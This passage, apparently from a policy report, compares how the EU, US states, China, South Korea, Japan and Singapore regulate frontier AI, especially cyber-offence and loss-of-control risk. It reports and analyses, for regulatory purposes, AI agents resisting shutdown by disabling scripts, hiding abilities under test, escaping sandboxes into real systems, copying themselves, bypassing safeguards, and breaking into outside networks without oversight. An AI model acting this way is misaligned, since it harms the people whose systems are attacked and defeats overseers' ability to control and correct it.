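| Evaluate | Which tests to run, and whether to estimate risk in words or numbers | All relevant results and at least five random samples from each test, with more on request |
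| Set tiers | Where each tier begins, and which tier is too dangerous | The unredacted Framework, within five business days of its confirmation |
| Use outside evaluators | Whom to choose among qualified candidates | Their reports, if available, or the reasons for having none |
| Accept or reject the risk | The size of the safety margin, and whether to go ahead | The justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
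| Add safeguards | Which ones to use | Their known limitations, and a comparison of the risk with and without them |
| Secure the weights | Which attackers to plan for beyond the minimum | The measures, and the reasons for any departure from the Code's list |
| Send the report | When new information calls for an update | The full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them |

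Companies do not need the AI Office's approval before release. The Office may receive the Model Report on the day the agent goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it believes the company is acting in good faith and has an interim version. How much it can check also depends on its staff. In July 2025 the drafters urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people (the Future of Life Institute reproduces their appeal). The public learns much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

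The Lyon company has to follow the same steps for loss of control, but the method fits less well there. The testers have no attacker to imitate, so they have to find out whether the agent itself would evade monitoring or copy itself to another machine. The company must define its tiers by what a model can do, and may also include the model's tendencies. If it uses capability alone, an agent that could escape but never tries would be in the same tier as one that tries repeatedly.

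### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Critics object most to providers setting their own risk limits. Two companies might each estimate a 0.5 percent chance per year that their model contributes to €1 billion of damage. If one accepts up to 1 percent and the other only 0.1 percent, the first will release its model and the second will not, and both could be following the Code. Papadatos notes this discretion in AI Frontiers and wants future laws to set explicit limits.

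CSET acknowledges the problem but argues that companies must define their limits in advance, which stops them from relaxing the limits just before a release. This is only partly true, because a signatory can revise its Framework if it records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. The Lyon company could therefore raise its limit from four networks to eight, but it would have to tell the Office. The Office could then challenge the new limit, since signatories must justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable.

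The drafters would presumably reply that fixed limits would soon be obsolete. They do not quite argue this about acceptance levels, but they reason this way elsewhere. They ask signatories to interpret the commitments by their purpose because AI is developing so quickly. In their statement they warn that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, could cover hundreds within a few years. They also recommend reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

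This is a good argument against fixed test scores but a weaker one against limits on harm. If the law had prohibited models that solve half of a particular set of hacking exercises, the limit would mean little once every new model solved them all. Papadatos gives the example of American aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Such a limit can stay the same while aircraft change.

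However, aviation regulators have decades of flight records to compare with their limit. Nobody has similar records for AI-assisted hacking, and a signatory may describe the risk as "moderate". Papadatos concedes that it is still hard for regulators to define standard thresholds for every risk. The drafters' decision to let each company choose its own limit is probably the only workable one for now, but more because risk is poorly measured than because AI is progressing quickly. Once companies can estimate expected damage with some confidence, that decision will be much harder to justify.

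### What signing means

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to comply with Article 55 either way. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories that follow the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance another way.

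Both CSET and AI Frontiers describe this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code. Under the chapter itself, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that follows the Code therefore has a strong case, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the law. The AI Office promised that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

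Twenty-six companies had signed by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

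A company that has not signed must comply through "alternative adequate means". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the company must explain why its methods are adequate, and the Commission then assesses the explanation. If Meta releases a model with systemic risk, it doesn't need to use tiers or write a Model Report in the Code's format, but it does need evidence that it has assessed and reduced the danger of cyberattacks. CSET expects the Code to indicate how thorough such evidence should be. If so, companies that refuse to sign will have some freedom to choose their methods but might not face a lower standard.

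### When a company modifies someone else's model

The Code is written as if it were always clear who the provider is. This is less clear when a second company retrains the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, cover this case. In the passage quoted by the news site PYMNTS, the second company becomes a provider only if it causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines set a threshold of a third of the original computation, but this is only an indicative criterion for such a change, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out.

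For the model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To use that much, the second company would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Training it on a billion tokens of successful cyberattacks could make it considerably more dangerous, but would take only about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of one percent of the compute originally used.

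Companies often don't know how much computation went into someone else's model. In that case, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, their limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models. This substitute limit can be stricter than the usual one. A company that retrains the 400-billion-parameter model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the limit if it knows the original figure, but exceeds the substitute of about 3.3 × 10^24 if it does not.

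A company that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for its modification. Its documentation has to describe only the changes and the new training data, not the whole model. The third-of-compute rule never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the developer later does to its own model counts as part of that model's lifecycle, even if it specialises the model for a new purpose. A signatory still has to update its Model Report if the change matters, and must finish a new risk assessment before it releases the changed version.

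The rule leaves the Commission some room to act against a company that turns a general model into a hacking tool. The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, and a large increase in cyber risk is arguably a "significant change" in systemic risk, however little computation it took. But the Commission has also told companies that they become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they exceed that threshold, and a small firm could reasonably rely on that.

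Much therefore depends on the original provider. Under the Code, it must consider before release how easily others could remove the safeguards, and test whether the safeguards survive hostile retraining. A provider cannot take back weights that it has let anyone download, so it has to get that assessment right before releasing them.

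## 2024 to 2026: American states write laws for frontier developers

In August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about the companies that build the largest models and the catastrophes those models might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that target much the same companies but impose lighter duties.

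### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Developers would also have needed a way to switch off the models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supplied computing power for training. A new state Board of Frontier Models, with nine members chosen by the governor and the legislature, would have overseen the field. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, among the bill's supporters.

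Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the cost and computation used to train a model are poor indicators of how dangerous it is. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how a model is used and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

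The first objection is a good one, as the protein model ESM3 shows. The second amounts to a preference for regulating uses, an approach that had suited general-purpose models poorly in the EU. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom then enlisted experts to advise the state. Their report appeared in 2025, and SB 53 adopts its key elements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The new law has no ban on risky releases, no shutdown duty, no oversight board and no duties for suppliers of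 computing power.

However, SB 53 still selects companies by the computation they use, and its rules depend no more on how customers use a model than the vetoed bill's did. The veto therefore changed developers' duties much more than it changed how the law selects developers. In its findings, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and left that problem to future legislation.

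### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must reach a minimum size, and the model must have done one of a few things listed in the law.

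A disaster is large enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it causes more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would suffice. Property can be intangible, which probably covers deleted data or stolen designs, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. All the harm must come from a single incident, a term the statute does not define.

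The definition covers three kinds of conduct by a model. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, information that is already public in much the same form, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

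California's definition includes helping a person build a weapon but not helping a person hack. If a ransomware gang uses a model to find software flaws and write malicious code but directs every step itself, its attack appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. Under the EU Code of Practice, the same use of a model is a central case of cyber offence.

The law is less clear if the gang picks a target and leaves an agent to work through the night. California's attorney general could argue that choosing a target is not supervision. The developer could reply that the gang could have stopped the agent at any moment. The statute does not define "cyberattack" or "meaningful" oversight, so a court would have to decide.

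The Californian definition works better than the Code's two definitions for agents that act on their own. The agent that broke into another company's server fitted neither of the Code's definitions well. In California, its conduct looks like a cyberattack without human oversight and may also count as evading the user's control, even though nobody wanted an attack. But the conduct counts only if it could lead to a disaster of the required size.

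California's definition also puts cyberattacks and control problems into binding text, while the AI Act leaves them to a recital and a voluntary code. New York and Illinois then copied the definition almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

### An attack that costs $200 million

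Suppose a large Californian developer sells an agent that maintains software for freight companies. With nobody supervising it, the agent breaks into the networks of 40 other companies and destroys their records. Each company loses $5 million, for a total of $200 million, and nobody is hurt.

The agent's conduct is on the list in all three state laws, but the attack is not a catastrophe under any of them because it causes no casualties and only a fifth of the required damage. It would also have fallen short under an earlier version of New York's bill, which defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

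The AI Act sets no such figures. If the 40 companies were European, an attack costing $200 million could meet the Act's test for systemic risk, though the provider would probably argue that the impact on the EU market was not significant.

Small changes to the facts can change the result under the state laws.

| What happens | Catastrophic in California, New York and Illinois? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
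| The agent acts alone, causes $200 million of damage and injures nobody | No | The damage is too small |
| The same attack, but 51 people are seriously injured | Yes | Casualties alone are enough |
| The agent acts alone and causes $1.2 billion of damage in one incident | Yes | The damage exceeds $1 billion |
| The agent carries out six unrelated attacks costing $200 million each | Probably not | The harm must come from a single incident |
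| A gang directs the model throughout and causes $1.2 billion of damage | Probably not | People supervise the attack |
| The attack costs $200 million and the victims' shares lose $2 billion in value | No | Lost share value does not count |

But the laws define catastrophic risk, which can exist before any harm occurs. If the agent could just as easily have entered 250 networks, the foreseeable damage was $1.25 billion, and the developer's model may have posed a catastrophic risk all along, even though the attack itself was not a catastrophe. After this attack, the developer would also struggle to argue that a larger one was unforeseeable. It is unclear how likely the larger attack must be, because none of the laws specifies what probability makes a risk "material". Whether the developer must report the attack depends on the laws' separate definition of a reportable incident.

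### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53 places its main duty on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. When the developer deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments.

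Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers, apart from small daily fines in New York and Illinois for missing registration papers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model and publishes nothing would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek those penalties against it.

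None of the three laws sets a level of risk that a developer must stay below. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model able to break into corporate networks until its safeguards stop 99 percent of test attacks. If the company releases such a model with safeguards that stop only 95 percent, it has broken its own framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million in California.

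The company could instead change its framework first, lowering the figure from 99 to 90 percent. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, and it could release the model in the meantime. Signatories of the EU Code can also revise their limits, but they have to justify the new ones to the AI Office. California's law requires a justification for the change but sets no standard for judging it.

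SB 53 still does more than confirm what companies were already doing. Previously, a company could abandon a voluntary safety policy without breaking any law specifically about such policies. Now it must follow the policy until it openly changes it. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise little. New York's law leaves slightly less room for this because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.

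Enforcement is another weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism seems fair, because SB 53 assigns no agency to inspect the companies. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also modest, at 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, although the state can seek it for each violation.

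SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. But "covered employee" includes only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds falsified test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

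### Models that stay inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so a company that keeps a model for its own engineers never has to publish a report for it. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such a model, so the state laws' rules on internal use may be the only ones that clearly apply.

The framework must explain how the developer reviews the risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages them afterwards, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services.

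A company might train a model that it considers too dangerous to sell and use it for eight months to write code and run experiments for the next model. The public may learn nothing about it. But if the company assesses the risk and keeps to the three-month schedule, the Office of Emergency Services will receive at least two summaries during that time, which might be how a government first learns that the model exists.

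How much the government learns depends on the company. SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment but doesn't prescribe what an assessment must contain, and the company writes the framework that governs it. The statute doesn't allow the Office to order the company to stop using the model. The summaries are confidential, and the Office's yearly public report covers only safety incidents.

California's law also lists the documents that officials may pass on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the list does not include these summaries. New York's law expressly allows its new office to share the summaries with other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. The New York office can also add reporting requirements, so it could probably specify what a summary must include, which in California would take a new law.

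### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with its own definitions and stricter rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows SB 53. It has lower fines than earlier drafts and omits their outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

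New York added a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement names the company's main owners and the people officials can contact. It contains nothing about safety tests, so the office learns who is responsible for a model without deciding whether it is safe enough. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

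Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it, according to the Daily Herald. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state-level model emerging from the three laws. The table shows where they still differ. Its Illinois entries are based on the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

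| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must have a framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
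| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for the main violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

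The audit is the most important difference, and Latham & Watkins confirm that the other two states' laws have no comparable requirement. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can require that they be viewed on its premises and not copied. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

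This partly answers the complaint that the authorities depend on leaks and suspicion. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. A competent auditor should notice if the company in the earlier example released its model with 95 percent protection when its framework required 99 percent.

But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, and the law lets the company choose its own limits. If the company's framework required 50 percent protection and its safeguards achieved 60, the auditor could confirm compliance. The auditor does not have to judge whether 50 percent was a sensible limit, but may recommend better procedures. Under the EU Code, by contrast, outside evaluators test the model itself.

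### California prepares for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations". These are auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. Companies may pay them at market rates but may not control their conclusions. AB 1405 creates a state registry and requires those who offer or conduct AI audits to join it, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

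SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit. Its main legal effect for developers is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A developer could use a good audit to argue that it had been careful, which may be a reason to pay for one.

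The version of the bill that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The final text has no commission and leaves the agency to consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

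MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards compulsory audits, and connects them with OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside systems. The timing fits that reading, since California's deadline for the criteria is the day Illinois' audit requirement begins, and developers who need an auditor acceptable in Illinois may well choose one that California has recognised. The Californian scheme also has no compute threshold, so an auditor could examine a small specialised model of the kind that worried Newsom in 2024 if its developer agreed.

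### The executive order against state laws

The states passed most of these laws against the wishes of the White House. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instructing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them, and called for a draft federal law to preempt them.

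An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so to remove SB 53 the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to preempt it. SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after the order. The order did not stop the states from legislating either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December and its amendments in March, and Illinois and California legislated again in the summer and autumn.

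Illinois Governor JB Pritzker gave federal inaction as a reason for signing SB 315. He said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling to, as quoted in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, made the same complaint about Washington in a statement from his office.

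All three state laws allow the state to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if the federal rules are equivalent or stricter. In Illinois, the federal rules must also require comparable independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve more state laws by preempting only those less strict than the federal one. Under that version, Illinois could probably keep its yearly audit unless Congress required something at least as demanding.

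## 2023 to 2026: China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom take other routes

South Korea has a law for highly capable models that uses the same threshold as California's, 10^26 FLOP. The other four countries have no such law in force. China regulates AI services offered to the public and has also issued policy documents on agents and safety. Japan has a statute that mostly promotes AI, Singapore publishes guidance, and the United Kingdom tests models without regulating their developers.

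### China regulates services for the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, but not companies that develop a model or use one internally without offering it to the public. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

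This trigger covers different companies than a compute threshold would. It covers a start-up with a small model and a popular chatbot, but not a laboratory that trains a very capable hacking model for its own engineers. The Measures deal with cybercrime mainly after the fact. A provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity, such as writing ransomware, must restrict or cut off the customer, keep records and report the case. The Measures don't require the provider to assess beforehand how well its model can write ransomware.

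China's Cybersecurity Law forbids supplying tools made specifically for breaking into networks, but this ban probably doesn't cover general-purpose models. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 mention AI for the first time. They commit the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks more closely, but give developers no new safety duties.

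### A Chinese policy for agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and two other agencies issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives a full English translation. The Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The AI Act and California's statute do not define the term.

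The Opinions call for dividing an agent's decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. For example, a purchasing agent might compare suppliers by itself, ask before placing an order, and leave signing a loan to a person. The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which group. Users must keep the final say even over what the agent does autonomously, and the agent must stay within its authorization.

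The Opinions also call for measures to prevent people from using agents for automated attacks, and they list loss of operational control as a technical risk, along with data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. In sensitive sectors, the authorities can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment and the rules of the platforms that distribute agents. A coding agent that could break into corporate networks would probably count as office software, because the Opinions sort agents by their use and likely effects and set no separate test of their abilities.

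Accounts of the document's legal force differ. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by The Tribune, describes rules that require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the document a set of high-level opinions, which fits the translated text better. Most of its points call on agencies and industry to research, explore or encourage something. Its safety provisions contain no penalties of their own, and filing and recalls must follow other laws and standards, so a developer could hardly be in breach of the Opinions alone.

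The Tribune reports that China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. China has also promised broader AI legislation and specific rules for agents in its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. In the meantime, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued security guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment*). On 4 November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary pact. It calls for risk assessments, monitoring and a mechanism that stops an agent when it behaves abnormally, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

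The government also wants people to use agents as widely as possible. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official warns of unauthorized actions and loss of control, but also cites a 2027 target of more than 70 percent adoption for smart devices, agents and similar products combined. The five-year plan sets a target of more than 90 percent for smart devices and agents by 2030, but does not specify how to calculate it. This ambition probably explains why the strict measures apply only to sensitive sectors.

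### Loss of control in China's safety framework

TC260 published a third version of its AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not binding, but it describes the events of 2026 more directly than any of the laws do.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) distinguishes three effects of AI on cybersecurity. First, attackers need less skill because they can give instructions in ordinary language. Second, defences built on fixed rules and known malware samples fall behind. Third, an agent with a legitimate task may overstep the rules, form the intention to attack by itself and carry out the attack. This third description is a better fit than either definition in the EU Code for the earlier example of the database agent that broke into another company's server.

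The framework treats the model's own behaviour as a separate risk. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has shown early signs of improving itself, and that people might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. One of the framework's five principles is that AI must always remain under human control.

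In May, Geopolitechs had reported that many Chinese experts were more relaxed about agents. They thought American fears assumed unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people could cap an agent's computing power, credit and access. This is a reasonable reply to stories about an agent quietly accumulating money and servers, but it is less convincing once an agent has broken through those limits. By September, the regulator was worried about that case. The Tribune quotes Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urging particular vigilance about models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

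An appendix sets out how to manage agents from start to finish. According to the Korean-language OhmyNews column *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke its credentials and shut down any processes still running. The column compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. These controls are sensible for the organisation running the agent, but they would do little about a model that can get around them.

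### Export controls with a cyber test

China's most specific text on cyber capability is a draft of export controls. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, on 16 October 2026. The draft would ban the export of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself, unless the technology was already public.

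Other technologies would need a licence, including systems that find and exploit software flaws, agents at the frontier of the industry, and frontier models. A model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters, was trained on at least 10^26 FLOP, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. A developer that wanted to release such a model's weights publicly would get an "automatic" licence. The commerce ministry has suggested that approval would be nearly immediate, but no automatic licensing procedure yet exists for technology. Colville thinks the aim is to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, but notes that the ministries could later use the licences to delay or block a release.

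The draft would therefore give China a compute threshold and a test of hacking ability, but only for exports. If a model failed the test, its developer could not export it, but the draft would not stop the developer from selling it within China. Foreign customers could also keep using frontier models over the internet without a licence.

### South Korea has a threshold and postpones the fines

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's duties into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both the safety and high-impact rules.

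The safety track is the closest Asian equivalent to the EU chapter on systemic risk. The presidential decree that implements the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training computation and adds criteria for how advanced and how risky the system is. According to Colville, OpenAI used about that much computation to train GPT-6 Astra, one of its most recent models, so that model probably meets the computation threshold.

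Article 32 requires the company behind such a system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article doesn't name cyberattacks, loss of control or AGI. An honest assessment would almost certainly cover hacking, but developers have no binding list of risks like the one that signatories of the EU Code accept.

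South Korea's high-impact rules cover ten fields, including energy, health care, hiring and lending, so an agent is not high-impact merely because it can hack. OhmyNews reports that the country has no national system for managing agents' identities, permissions and retirement, although its AI Safety Institute has worked with Singapore on principles for managing the risks of agents.

Even where a duty clearly applies, South Korea can do little to a company that ignores it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for a fine, including failing to appoint a local representative, refusing to let inspectors in and disobeying a corrective order. A company that neglected its risk assessment would thus normally be fined only if it defied an order to correct the failure. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global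 standard for frontier AI regulation*. By comparison, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

For now the ministry is not imposing even these fines. In November 2025 it announced a grace period of at least one year along with the draft decree (MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration says the ministry will also generally put off investigations, except after serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. A costly cyberattack that hurt nobody might therefore not be investigated.

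Critics regard this as effectively a suspension of the law. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". However, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves. Companies have therefore been legally bound by them since January 2026. The grace period cannot end before late January 2027, so although cautious companies will have prepared for its end, others have had little reason to hurry.

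### Japan promotes AI and asks for cooperation

Japan's Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to adopt a national AI plan. It applies to AI technology in general, with no compute threshold and no special class for the most capable models.

Japan's Act requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but it has no penalty for those that do not. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. If a Japanese company released a model that could break into hospital networks, officials could ask how it had tested the model and recommend safeguards. If the company refused to answer, it would be failing to cooperate but would face no further consequences under the Act.

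The Act's closest reference to cyber capability is its mention of the use of AI for crime among the dangers that call for transparency and other precautions. It does not deal separately with agents or AGI. Criminal law still applies to people who misuse models. In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used chatbots to help him write ransomware, although he had no background in the field. The case concerned his use of the answers, and the chatbots' developers were not on trial.

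### Singapore writes guidance for the companies that use agents

Singapore was early to write separate guidance for AI agents. Its media and technology authority, IMDA, launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, the day South Korea's law took effect. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises.

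Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises the framework's four parts: assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users act responsibly. For example, a shipping company using an agent to rebook delayed cargo might let it read schedules but not the payroll, set a spending limit, and name an employee who must approve any booking that cannot be cancelled.

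Compliance is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The guidance covers every organisation deploying agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from someone else. If the shipping company ignored the government's guidance and its agent damaged a customer's system, the customer's lawyers could raise this in court, though it is uncertain how much weight the court would give it.

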